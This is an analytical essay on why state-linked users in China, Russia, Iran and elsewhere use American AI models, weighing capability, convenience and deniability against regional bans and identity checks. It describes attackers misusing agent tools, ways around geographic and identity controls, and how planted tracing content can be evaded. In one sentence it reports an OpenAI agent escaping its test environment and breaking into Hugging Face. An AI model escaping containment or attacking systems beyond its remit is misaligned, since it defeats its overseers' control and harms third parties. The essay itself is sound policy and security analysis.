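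Much of the recorded use outside hacking doesn't fit this explanation. The Chinese police unit wanted a daily report, the state security bureau wanted briefings that followed a template, and Politology's coordinator wanted job descriptions. The tests don't measure this kind of writing, but it takes far less skill than breaking into a hardened network. The influence effort with 300 operators was already using Chinese models on local machines for similar work. Claude may have produced somewhat better prose or needed fewer corrections, but a police analyst had little need for the extra ability if a lawful domestic model could write the report.

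## The second explanation: convenience and cost

An analyst who doesn't need the best model may still want the one that takes the least trouble, whether that means spending money, spending time or getting permission. An employee who wants new software may have to wait for a manager's approval, a purchase order and a security review, none of which a personal chatbot account requires.

A user chose an American service for convenience if they would have finished the job without it, though more slowly or at greater expense. There was a capability gap if they would have had to give up or hand in something much worse. The user who looked for informants in Syria spoke no Arabic, but may still have used Claude only for convenience, because Chinese models also translate Arabic and a contractor can hire a translator.

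### The argument from divided organisations

The argument from convenience starts from the fact that a state is not a single decision-maker:

1. Offices, contractors and individual employees do much of a state's work, and many of them choose their own software.
2. They benefit from a quick and cheap tool, while the state bears most of the harm if a foreign company reads their work.
3. For some tasks, an American service is the quickest or cheapest tool they can get.
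4. Their superiors can't see or prevent every such choice.
5. So some of them will use American services even if the state would rather they didn't.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem: someone who acts on another's behalf also has interests of their own.

There is good evidence that individuals often make the choice to use a commercial model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes several banned users with apparent links to Chinese government entities, and concludes that their use looked "individual rather than institutional". One wanted a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs whom the authorities consider high-risk. Another wanted daily summaries of news relevant to China. They mostly asked for documents, and did not use ChatGPT to carry out the monitoring.

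The Chinese state security bureau that wrote a manual for using Claude is a counterexample, since a whole office had adopted the model. But a local bureau can also want something that Beijing doesn't, and official guidelines suggest that this worries Beijing. In *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, China's internet regulator encourages offices at every level to use AI for paperwork and surveillance. It urges lower levels to use the same systems as their superiors and warns them against adopting models haphazardly. According to a summary by the People's Government of Hunan Province, staff must also keep state secrets, work secrets and sensitive information out of nonclassified models.

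The regulator doesn't recommend a model or explain how to choose one, so an analyst in a small bureau may feel pressure to use AI without having an approved tool that works well.

Some offices seem to have installed new tools before anyone approved them. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that Chinese agencies and state companies received notices in March against installing OpenClaw, an agent tool, on office computers. Some notices told staff to report any existing installations to their superiors. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that some employees were also barred from installing it on personal phones that used the company's network. OpenClaw is not an American model service, so this is evidence about how offices adopt software, not about whose models they prefer.

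Bans like this can also be a sign of demand. PYMNTS's *China Weighs Blocking Foreign Access to Top AI Models* cites a CNBC report that Alibaba put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software and barred its employees from using Anthropic's tools at work. Alibaba develops the Qwen models, so its engineers had a strong domestic alternative. The ban may have been partly retaliation, since Anthropic had accused Alibaba of illicit conduct a month earlier, but it also suggests that employees were using the tools.

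Contractors also stand between the state and the people who do the hacking. *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools*, an October 2026 warning from the FBI, CISA, NSA and agencies from six other countries, describes hackers whose work the Chinese company Integrity Technology Group had enabled. DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* describes another Chinese security company that secretly works for the army and the Ministry of State Security. Both cases show that much of the work happens outside government offices, though neither shows which AI models the contractors use.

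The claim that the state bears most of the harm is less certain. A Chinese official who gives work secrets to an American company could lose their job or go to prison. But that risk only deters someone who expects to be caught, and providers' reports usually describe such users without naming them.

### A hacking-tool startup from the inside

The providers' logs show what a user asked, but not the rest of the working day. The screenshots that the security firm CyCraft found give a rare view of daily work at the hacking-tool startup, which had about ten staff. The screenshots were on a shared drive that anyone could open, and the most recent dated from February 2026.

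According to a Bloomberg story republished by NDTV, the startup charged 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000) for its software. Its customers were hacking groups that each ran their own campaigns.

Programmers often ask a chatbot when they get stuck, and the startup's request for help with the stolen Signal database looks like the same habit, unless it had already tried a Chinese model that failed. Either way, the startup left thousands of screenshots of its hacking on an open drive, so its staff probably weren't thinking hard about what OpenAI keeps in its logs.

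This also shows how a state-backed group can benefit from an American model without choosing to use it. If the customer whose activity overlaps with Mustang Panda's was in fact that group, it bought a finished tool and had no particular reason to know or care which model the developer had used to help write it.

### What a subscription replaces

The published cases don't include salaries or AI bills, so the cost comparison requires some assumptions. The figures below use the Bloomberg story's exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

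| Item | Cost per month | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst | $1,480 | Assumption: 10,000 yuan, including overheads |
| One software engineer | $2,970 | Assumption: 20,000 yuan, including overheads |
| One subscription for heavy use | $200 | Assumption |
| The same access from a cheap reseller | $20 | The assumed price, at the 90% discount found on the grey market |
| A server for a large open-weight model | $5,200 | Assumption: $250,000 spread over four years, without electricity or staff |

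With 21 working days in a month, an engineer costs about $141 a day. A $200 subscription pays for itself if it saves the engineer a day and a half each month, and the reseller's version pays for itself if it saves little more than an hour. For the startup, with ten such engineers, a single sale would cover six to eleven weeks of wages, so it could easily afford subscriptions for everyone.

The saving is larger when a model replaces several people. If the religious-affairs desk's lone operator did the work of five people, Claude replaced four analysts, whose wages would come to $5,920 a month, about thirty times the price of the subscription. If wages were half as high and the subscription cost twice as much, the ratio would still be seven to one. These figures leave out the time the operator spent checking Claude's work, which could be considerable.

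Market prices for criminal services also suggest that the labour is valuable. The security company Group-IB reports that a Russian-language developer charges $3,000 a month for AsmCrypt, a service that hides malware from security products. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, had Claude do similar work. The group's bill isn't public, and a group that runs agents constantly through the API could pay far more than $200.

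Some users pay nothing. According to Anthropic, the Iranian malware developer whose open requests Claude mostly refused was using free accounts, spread across 16 organisations with one operator each. Other hackers use stolen API keys, so the keys' owners pay for the usage.

The server comparison may help explain why large and small organisations behave differently. On these assumptions, a server costs as much as 26 subscriptions, so it's a poor purchase for a single analyst. For an organisation with 300 operators, subscriptions would cost $60,000 a month, enough for eleven servers. This is consistent with the Chinese influence effort of that size, which ran DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines. But cost may not have been the reason, as local models also keep the work away from foreigners. Someone in that effort who knew about the local models still had ChatGPT polish the status reports.

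### Why not use a cheap Chinese service?

All these savings come from using a model instead of a person, and a Chinese model would save almost as much or more. Cost is therefore a good reason for a state office to use AI, but not to choose an American model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's figures, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude and $1.19 with DeepSeek. Twenty hours of the assumed engineer's time, roughly what an expert would need for one of the institute's networks, would cost about $350.

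The price difference is too small to deter many people, though. An office with a flat subscription doesn't pay for each task, and a deadline can make an hour of an engineer's time worth more than the wage. Wages alone wouldn't justify choosing Claude if it saved an engineer one more hour on an attack than DeepSeek but cost $84 more.

Chinese services also seem to save time. Someone in China can open DeepSeek's website immediately, whereas using ChatGPT or Claude means setting up a VPN, finding a foreign phone number or dealing with a reseller. This is the most serious problem for the convenience explanation, because people who want to avoid trouble would be expected to choose the service that is easier to reach.

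One answer is that many users had already gone through it for other reasons. Programmers who use Claude for civilian jobs can use it for a military one with no extra trouble, as the Russian drone freelancers apparently did. An Iranian developer also seems to have used Claude for every job. Anthropic describes a single account used to compile handbooks for targeting American naval forces and to work on business software for Iranian state systems, including parts of a surveillance platform that reads number plates.

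Censorship may be another reason. DeepSeek's public chatbot avoids subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, which is inconvenient for a censor or police analyst whose job is to read and write about them. One of the users in OpenAI's 2025 report wanted news summaries covering the anniversary of the massacre and the Dalai Lama's birthday. None of the published cases shows that censorship drove someone to an American model.

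An analyst trying to avoid asking for permission might also prefer a foreign service because their superiors can't inspect it, though this is speculation. Entering police secrets into DeepSeek's public website would break the same rule as entering them into ChatGPT, but a Chinese company would be more likely to hand the records to the analyst's boss.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a team that probably worked at a private Chinese technology firm with provincial government clients. The team used VPNs to reach ChatGPT and had it write posts blaming American data centres for high electricity prices. OpenAI says it can't determine why the team chose an American model over a Chinese one.

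### What ready-made agent tools save

Hackers and engineers have a better reason to find an American service convenient, because it can come with a working agent tool. A model by itself only produces text. To make it act, a developer needs software that gives it the goal and the history so far, turns its answer into a command, runs the command and returns the result. The software must repeat this many times while keeping track of the task, and handle commands that fail or produce more output than fits in the model's memory.

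A competent programmer can build a basic version in a day or two. Making it run reliably for several hours takes much longer, and someone has to maintain it. Claude Code's users get this work already done.

The hackers who combined Claude Code with DeepSeek relied on this ready-made work. Claude Code ran commands and kept their sessions going, according to Cyber Security News (2026). *Chinese-Speaking Hackers Use Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek AI Agents* (Kathir, 2026) describes a second campaign against government systems that used all three companies' models.

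These combinations show that people can have the convenience of the tool without using its maker's model. Claude Code runs on the user's own computer and can send its requests to another company's model, so a hacker may be able to use Anthropic's software without an Anthropic account.

Public attack frameworks have removed much of the remaining advantage. Anthropic says that PentAGI and similar frameworks reproduce much of the structure that GTG-1002 had to build around Claude in 2025, and that several of the operations it disrupted in 2026 used these frameworks or their derivatives. Packaged frameworks are also spreading among state-linked hackers. *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the China-linked group Vapor Panda used one such framework, ARTEX, and that investigators confirmed activity after a break-in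 at nine of the targets.

Nine out of more than 200 is under 5%, although some break-ins may not have been confirmed. The security company Darktrace tested an agent framework against its own product and found that the framework's broad scanning gave defenders earlier warning. Darktrace has an interest in that result because it sells the product, but the result fits Google's finding that automated attacks are easier to detect. A hacker who downloads a public framework doesn't have to build one, but still has to make it harder to detect and get access to a model.

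### Do elite services care about convenience?

A common objection is that convenience explains why clerks and contractors use commercial models, but not why elite intelligence services do, since they have large budgets, skilled engineers and strict secrecy rules. This is partly right, because a service like Russia's foreign intelligence agency is unlikely to choose a tool because it costs only $200 a month.

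But skilled staff are scarce even in a rich organisation, and elite hackers have dull work too. OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) describes banned accounts that used infrastructure related to APT5 and APT15, two established Chinese hacking groups. The accounts' users asked for help with scripting, translation, troubleshooting and vulnerability research. Except perhaps for the vulnerability research, such groups could do this work without ChatGPT but would be glad to finish it sooner.

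The same is true of the China-linked group whose campaigns made the security firm Volexity suspect it was using language models. OpenAI found overlapping activity on ChatGPT, which suggests that the group used an American model for at least some of its AI work. The users wrote phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese and repaired their malware. OpenAI concluded that they mainly wanted "incremental efficiency in existing workflows". In at least one case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, a mistake one wouldn't expect from people worried about exposure.

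GTG-20006 is much harder to explain this way. A translated email reveals little, but this group let Claude run commands inside victims' networks and organise the stolen files. If the group does belong to Russian intelligence, the same agency gained from the faster work and would suffer if Anthropic noticed. The operators had built Claude into their phishing, malware and data theft, so it would be surprising if nobody in charge knew, though individuals may have used it to save effort without telling their superiors. If their superiors did approve, they must have thought either that Claude was worth the risk of discovery or that discovery would do them little harm.

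## The third explanation: deniability

Governments have long planned for the possibility that their covert operations will be discovered. NSC 10/2, a 1948 American directive on covert operations, required that the government be able to "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" for any that were uncovered. Deniability in this sense means that a state can credibly say it was not involved.

Suppose a spy reads a foreign ministry's email. The spy's government has deniability if the ministry suspects it but can't make a convincing case. Deniability is easy to confuse with secrecy, which means that nobody notices the activity, and with cover, which means that the activity looks like someone else's, such as a criminal gang's.

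A denial may satisfy newspaper readers without fooling a foreign intelligence service. The intelligence historians Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argued in 2018 that many covert operations were open secrets and that governments went ahead with them anyway. States can also make denial easier by keeping their distance from the people who carry out an operation. Tim Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) distinguishes governments that direct hackers closely from those that support them loosely or merely tolerate them. More distance makes a denial more believable but gives the government less control.

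Deniability can explain why states use American models only if using a foreign service gives a state more deniability than running a model on its own computers.

### AI and the habits of hacker groups

Investigators recognise a hacking group partly by its habits, such as the malware it reuses and the way its programmers write code. Widely used tools reveal fewer of these habits than custom ones, and a model can rewrite custom code until it no longer looks like the group's earlier work.

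The security company Bitdefender may have found an example. *SilkParasite* (Zugec, 2026) describes a spying campaign against governments in Central Asia that used seven families of remote-control malware, five of them previously unknown. The programmers worked in four languages and deliberately avoided any resemblance to older malware. Two programs in different languages had such similar designs that they may have come from one plan, which an AI assistant can easily turn into code in several languages. The programmers also left test code and placeholder encryption keys in the finished malware. From these signs, Bitdefender concluded with medium confidence that skilled people had used AI to help write it.

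Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, argues that if other groups do the same, investigators will find it much harder to tell which attacks belong together. This is Uren's conclusion, not Bitdefender's, but it is reasonable because a group that can easily produce a new set of tools for each campaign gives investigators less to compare.

Bitdefender still linked the campaign to China with medium confidence. One of the two older malware families had a known connection to a Chinese espionage group, some network addresses belonged to China Unicom, and the victims were of interest to China. The operators also sent their commands during working hours in a time zone that includes China. AI-written code doesn't change a group's targets or working hours. Bitdefender did not name a group, and The Times of Central Asia notes that Bitdefender's finding doesn't establish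 that the Chinese authorities were involved.

None of this requires an American model. Zugec doesn't identify the AI that the programmers used, and an open-weight model on a private server can also rewrite a program in another language. American models did much better than DeepSeek on the US government's test of that skill, so a group might get cleaner results from Claude. But then a capability gap would explain the choice, and the group would be letting Anthropic log its activity in return for better code.

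### Contractors and stolen keys

Contractors give a state deniability whichever model they use. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that used Claude to write and rewrite the sites' articles. The sites published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, most favourable to its government. Anthropic could not confirm who had paid for the work and found no evidence that any government had directed it. If there was a government client, it kept its deniability even though Anthropic had the agency's prompts.

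Stolen API keys provide cover because the requests appear to come from the key's owner. The activist who attacked European political parties rotated between stolen keys to blend in with their owners' normal traffic. In another case, criminals used a key stolen from one victim to run attacks for about three weeks. Anthropic's accounts of the Russian and Chinese espionage groups don't mention stolen keys, so its best examples of this kind of cover don't involve states.

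A stolen key also gives only partial cover. It hides the user's name, but the requests still reach the provider, so Anthropic could follow the activist's campaign from one target to the next.

### What users tell a model

A model is more useful when it has more information about the job, so people tell it things they hide from others. The Moscow procurement manager's emails presented the buyer as an unnamed research organisation. But the manager also had Claude write briefings for the design bureau's director, and these are clear evidence of intent because they described the scheme as a way around European trade controls and cited those controls.

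The influence operation linked to United Arab Emirates officials was designed to be deniable. In internal reports, it called the apparent independence of its roughly 300 fake influencer accounts its "greatest strategic asset", and it left the UAE out of the testimony it wrote for the UN. This might have fooled diplomats in Geneva, but the operator had revealed the connection to an American company by giving Claude a file of standing instructions that named senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work.

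A provider's records can also show what a state doesn't know. A Chinese user who claimed to edit an internal defence publication asked Claude about a microwave weapon for stopping drone swarms, days after the weapon was publicly disclosed. Over dozens of sessions, the user tried to work out which device generated the microwaves and who supplied it, hoping to copy the weapon and find ways to defeat it. An American counterintelligence officer with access to those sessions would learn what the Chinese side didn't know and which supplier might need protection.

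Anthropic says it shares intelligence from such cases with authorities where appropriate, as it did after an Iranian user compiled handbooks for targeting American naval forces.

Some users could have avoided this exposure but didn't. The Chinese researcher who set the air-defence software's default targets to sites in Taiwan had a self-hosted model on an internal network, but did enough of this work in Claude for Anthropic to see the change. Someone choosing tools for deniability would have kept the Taiwan scenario off Claude.

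SilkParasite's operators had a similar problem with a different kind of foreign service, Google Drive. One of their programs received its commands through a shared folder, so its traffic looked like ordinary office work, which helped hide it from the victims' network monitoring. But the folder also recorded when the operators issued commands, and Bitdefender used the times of 37 commands to infer their working hours, which made the operation harder to deny.

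### The same operation on a private server

A hypothetical contractor breaks into a foreign ministry's email twice, using the same malware, relays and working hours. The contractor uses an American model through a reseller the first time, and an open-weight model on its own server for the same work the second time.

| Who is looking | What they could learn from the first operation | What they could learn from the second |
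|---|---|---|
| The ministry and its investigators | Malware, relay addresses, working hours, stolen files | The same |
| The model's provider | Prompts, plans, targets, mistakes and the reseller's account | Nothing |
| The reseller | The customer's payment details and possibly the prompts | Nothing, as there is no reseller |
| The American government | Its own intelligence, plus what the provider shares or a court orders it to hand over | Its own intelligence |
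| The public | What the ministry, its investigators or the provider publish | What the ministry or its investigators publish |

The private server is at least as deniable as the hosted model in every row. Hackers can still be careless with their own machines. Both the Chinese hackers who combined Claude Code with DeepSeek and the hacking-tool startup left their files open to anyone. But those leaks were mistakes, whereas the provider of a hosted model receives the prompts in normal use.

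One possible advantage of using a foreign AI service is that people may not believe a state would do so. Such doubts made a Chinese denial of the GTG-1002 campaign more believable, but this helped only after Anthropic had caught the hackers and announced it. If the hackers had used a private server, Anthropic would have made no announcement to dispute.

The ministry in the first operation might never connect the break-in to the provider's records. Chocron and colleagues describe a real example from 2026, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face saw the attack and OpenAI separately noticed something wrong with its test, but the attack's source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

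Their proposal for tracing agents would let victims and providers combine what they know:

1. An authorised body, such as a police agency, puts distinctive content where the agent will read it.
2. It notes roughly when the agent reads the content.
3. It sends the content and that time window to the provider.
4. The provider searches its logs for a match and finds the session and account.

The planted content can be as simple as an invented reference code. A careful operator could remove the code by having software rewrite everything before the model sees it. For such operators, the researchers plant a combination of features the agent needs for its task, such as a web page's subject, layout and style. Removing these features also makes the agent worse at its job. In the researchers' tests, the codes worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to evade them, and the subtler signals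 held up against attempts to disguise them.

The method needs the provider's cooperation, and someone has to place the planted content where the agent will read it. It also identifies only an account, which may belong to a reseller or to the owner of a stolen key. If providers adopted it, the first operation would still become harder to deny, but the second would be unaffected because there is no provider to ask.

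### How Beijing sees the leak

Chinese authorities have repeatedly warned about sending data to foreign services. In June 2026, the Ministry of State Security warned developers about the relay services many of them use to reach American models, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). It said some relays stored users' data without adequate encryption, that this data could be leaked or sold, and that some relays contained backdoors that could be used to spy on developers' devices. GTG-1002's choice of targets matched the likely goals of this same ministry.

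A month later, a vulnerability database affiliated with China's industry ministry warned that some versions of Claude Code had a "security backdoor". *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports the database's claim that the tool could send users' locations and identifiers to Anthropic without their consent. The tool's engineer described the feature as an experiment to prevent abuse and said it would be rolled back, according to Pakistan Today's *China warns of backdoor in Anthropic Claude Code* (2026). In *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*, Chow (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had never authorised people in China to use Claude Code.

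The episode shows a further risk for a state user. A VPN can hide someone's location from a website, but an agent tool runs on the user's own computer and may be able to detect more. Still, the database's advice to institutions was to uninstall the affected versions of Claude Code or upgrade to one without the suspect code, not to stop using the tool altogether.

Dang reports in *China's top spy agency warns officials to avoid storing classified data* that the Ministry of State Security has also told officials not to keep classified information on cloud services, calling cloud data "a major focus of foreign spy agencies". That advice applies equally to a chatbot run by a foreign company, though it isn't specifically about AI. These warnings suggest that Beijing sees foreign services mainly as a leak risk. They don't show what Chinese intelligence tells its own hackers, and Moscow may weigh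 the risk differently.

### Motive, side benefit or cost

For police and domestic security offices, using a foreign service that logs requests has almost only drawbacks. A Chinese police unit has little need to deny monitoring petitioners, which is part of its official work, but it has reason to keep their names from an American company. The state security bureau that asked Claude for the route of a march in Vancouver had more to deny, and its request left a record of its interest.

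Governments do benefit from deniability when they hire contractors, but it comes from the hiring rather than from the use of a commercial model. Anthropic had only low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security was behind the recruitment effort in Syria. The link would probably have been even harder to find if the contractor had used DeepSeek on a private server.

Deniability matters especially to propagandists, because their work is less persuasive when readers know who paid for it. Politology's coordinator in Bangui had Claude remove signs of machine writing so that the scripts would pass as the work of local journalists. Propagandists therefore want fluent, natural text, which an American model may write better than other models. But the need for deniability doesn't explain why they would let a foreign company log their work if another model wrote well enough.

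Another kind of deniability available to scientists concerns the purpose of the work rather than who ordered it. Research on a dangerous virus may lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and the scientists themselves may not know which their government wants. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. In one of Anthropic's own cases, a researcher who redesigned toxins for a national programme asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic could see this request, even though the reports themselves may have been deniable.

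Using a foreign AI service makes an elite spy group's operations less deniable, though such groups may not care very much. Hamid Kashfi, a researcher who studies Iranian hackers, told Uren that people in Iran had regarded being named in American sanctions as a "stamp of approval", and that some hackers had received rewards for it. Washington publicly blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds breach, but the service's hacking group, Midnight Blizzard, kept working. Uren expects groups like SilkParasite to recover from exposure faster now that AI helps them rebuild their tools.

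Losing secrecy during an operation is more damaging than being publicly named. If GTG-20006 does belong to Russian intelligence, it probably cared less about being named in another report than about the chance that Anthropic would warn a drone manufacturer while the hackers were still copying the company's email.

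## Regional bans and know-your-customer checks

Most state users of American models had to get past a rule that barred them as customers. Anthropic and OpenAI don't serve China, Russia or Iran, and they enforce this with regional bans and, increasingly, know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

### What a provider can check

| Check | What the provider looks at | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Internet address and phone number | Both appear to come from a served country |
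| Payment | The card's country and billing address | Someone with an accepted card is paying |
| Identity document | A government ID, often with a live selfie | The document looks genuine and its holder took part in the check |
| Company ownership | Registration and shareholder records | The recorded owners aren't from a banned country |
| Purpose | The customer's description of its work | What the customer claims it will do |

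None of these checks establishes who a person works for. A contractor for a Chinese ministry who lives in Singapore, pays with a local card and holds a genuine passport could pass every check honestly except the question about purpose, which would require a lie.

### The companies' rules

Neither OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* nor Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* lists China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. OpenAI may suspend anyone who uses its services from an unlisted country or offers access there. It also blocks customers who pay with cards from those countries, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*.

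The two lists differ on some smaller states. In spring 2026, OpenAI served Mali, Yemen and the Central African Republic, but Anthropic did not. Politology's coordinator in Bangui therefore broke Anthropic's regional rule by using Claude there, but could have used ChatGPT without breaking OpenAI's. The invoices tied to Politology gave an address in Madrid, which would pass a billing-address check at either company.

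Regional bans don't affect governments in served countries. Both companies serve the United Arab Emirates, so an influence operation run from there for Emirati officials would break their usage rules but not their regional bans.

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional ban, which had been based on location, to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country it doesn't serve (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Chinese companies had been using Claude through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate.

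The ownership rule works only if the customer signs up as a company. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* summarises a news report on how two large Chinese firms got access. Ant, a payments group, gave staff corporate Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, let engineers claim personal subscriptions on expenses, which they used through VPNs. Anthropic could catch Ant's arrangement by checking who owned the corporate customer, but that check doesn't work on the personal accounts of ByteDance's engineers.

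Anthropic began asking some users for proof of identity in April 2026. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals need a physical government ID, accepted from most countries, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic's systems can trigger the check when an account shows signs of resale or of use from a banned country, and the company bans accounts that fail.

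OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a stricter check with a milder penalty. The ID must come from a supported country, each person can verify only one account or organisation, and a business may have to explain what it does. But OpenAI requires the check only for particular products and models, and a customer who fails can keep using whatever they already had access to.

A regional ban can also let a provider act against use that its content filters don't block. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher built an atlas of animal venom toxins and a program for redesigning them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas also covered targets that cause paralysis. The work was part of a state-supported programme.

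Anthropic's safeguard classifier let most of this work through, as it did for the researcher who redesigned toxins for a national programme. This was by design, because the classifier restricts information about known biological weapons, and these researchers were working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for evading its regional restrictions, so it didn't have to establish that anyone intended harm.

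### The market for access in China

People in China who want a Western model often start with a VPN and a foreign phone number and payment method. That generally works for ChatGPT, according to WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. Anthropic enforces its restrictions more aggressively, and users often complain that it suspended their accounts without warning despite these precautions. Some people therefore buy accounts on Telegram or the shopping site Taobao, while start-ups and other professional users turn to proxy resellers for steadier access.

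WIRED's reporter met academics and engineers in China who preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told WIRED that Chinese policymakers and engineers have few qualms about using American products. He thinks Americans are more likely to see a rival's product as tainted. If he's right, Chinese officials' use of Claude seems puzzling partly because Americans assume those officials share this view.

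*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes reselling Claude access as a supply chain in which hardly anyone runs more than one or two links. Account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk, and other businesses supply the phone numbers and payment cards. The reseller pools the accounts and tries to replace each one before Anthropic notices it. Customers pay in yuan through Alipay or WeChat. When Anthropic bans an account, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian thinks a new proxy can be running within hours.

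Identity checks have added another link to this chain. According to Qian, agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people to complete the verification. She relies on informal conversations and desk research, so it's unclear how common this is. But a similar black market formed earlier around Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that identifies people by their irises, and scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30.

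Many users may not need any of this. Qian wrote that she could still reach Claude from mainland China through a VPN without triggering an identity check.

Anthropic says proxy services that resell access often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. The owner of a stolen key has already passed any checks the provider required, so stricter checks at sign-up don't stop the thief.

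A reseller can also be a front for a Chinese AI company. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax wanted to use conversations from the reseller's customers as training data. The product range is weak evidence of that motive, since any reseller would stock what customers can't easily buy elsewhere, but a company would still need some reason to hide its ownership and sell its competitors' products.

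Qian reports that Chinese developers suspect other resellers of making their real profit by selling customers' conversations, though nobody has established how widespread this is. A police analyst who uses a reseller may therefore expose the same report to an American provider, the reseller and whoever buys the reseller's logs.

People who buy access through unofficial services may not get the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three such services and found signs that some were not supplying the models they advertised. In one result that Qian cites, a supposed Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while Google's official service scored about 84%. A hacker who buys "Claude" for its ability could end up with something weaker than the DeepSeek model they could have run themselves. A regional ban can therefore reduce what users get from American models even when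 it doesn't keep them out, because it pushes them towards sellers they can't trust.

### Can an identity check keep a state out?

The argument for KYC is that a provider that knows its customers can refuse the ones who work for hostile states. It needs four premises:

1. The person who passes the check is the person who uses the account.
2. A state can't supply a false or borrowed identity that passes.
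3. The provider can tell from the identity that the person or firm works for the state.
4. Every provider and reseller of a comparable model makes the check.
5. So people working for the state can't get a comparable model.

Resellers, recruited strangers and stolen keys can all give someone access to an account that was verified under another person's identity. A selfie shows who was in front of the camera on the day of the check, but someone else may be using the account a week later. Asking for selfies more often would make borrowed identities more expensive, but it would be awkward for API customers, whose software sends requests at all hours with nobody in front of a camera.

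Unlike an ordinary criminal, a state can also issue real documents in false names. The Russian officers whom Britain charged over the 2018 Salisbury poisoning had travelled under aliases on genuine Russian passports. A provider can refuse Russian passports, but intelligence services sometimes obtain other countries' papers too. In 2022, Dutch intelligence exposed Sergey Cherkasov, a Russian military intelligence officer who had lived for years as a citizen of Brazil, a country that both Anthropic and OpenAI serve.

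An intelligence service would not spend years building a false identity to get a chatbot account, because it could pay a stranger to take the verification selfie. But most of the users in the published cases had fewer options. A local police bureau or a small contractor probably can't get passports in false names, so it would have to buy access from the same dealers as everyone else.

Knowing a customer's real identity often reveals little about who employs them. The two undergraduates in Changsha and the Russian drone freelancers were probably not on any sanctions list. Sanctions lists work better against companies. The US Treasury sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, the company behind some of China's government-linked hacking, in January 2025, so a provider that screened its customers should recognise the name. The same screening would not flag an employee who signed up from home with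 their own passport.

The last premise is false for most work, because someone who can't pass Anthropic's check can try another provider, go to a reseller or download an open-weight model. Any of these is good enough for a daily police report. The premise is closer to true for the hardest hacking tasks, since only a few companies sell models that can do them. Those companies could plausibly all make the same check, but a single careless reseller would still give blocked users access.

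Know-your-customer checks are unlikely to stop an intelligence service that is determined to use an American model. They should have more effect on people who chose one for convenience. An analyst who wants to save an hour on a report has little reason to spend that hour looking for an identity to borrow, and may switch to DeepSeek instead.

### The experience of banks

Banks have checked their customers' identities for decades. In the United States, the Patriot Act of 2001 requires them to verify who opens an account. They must also report suspicious transactions, and regulators can fine them heavily if they don't comply.

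Know-your-customer checks would probably help AI providers less than they help banks, because money is easier to trace than text. A person who lends a bank account to a criminal has to pass the money on, usually through another bank that keeps its own records. A reseller of model access only has to pass on the model's answers, and it can do so without leaving a record that an investigator could find.

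Identity checks depend on the people who carry them out, even when the law requires them. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this in *Global Shell Games*, first published in 2012. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company anonymously, they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms that create companies for clients, across 182 countries. International standards require someone to establish who really owns such a company. The researchers randomly varied the emails so that some presented a low-risk customer and others suggested corruption or terrorist financing.

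In 48% of replies, firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% they didn't ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made no difference, while offering extra money for confidentiality made them less likely to ask for documents.

These rates understate the problem because a customer can keep trying. If 22% of the firms that reply ask for nothing, and each reply is independent, a customer who gets ten replies has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.78¹⁰) of finding at least one firm that asks for nothing.

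The same problem applies to resellers of AI models, since a customer needs only one that doesn't check who its customers are. There are only a few frontier developers, so a government could supervise them far more easily than thousands of small firms around the world. But their customer checks have the same weaknesses as company registration. If a provider checks the registration number of a shell company like MiniMax's, it will find a real company, and it can learn who owns that company only if somebody recorded the owner correctly.

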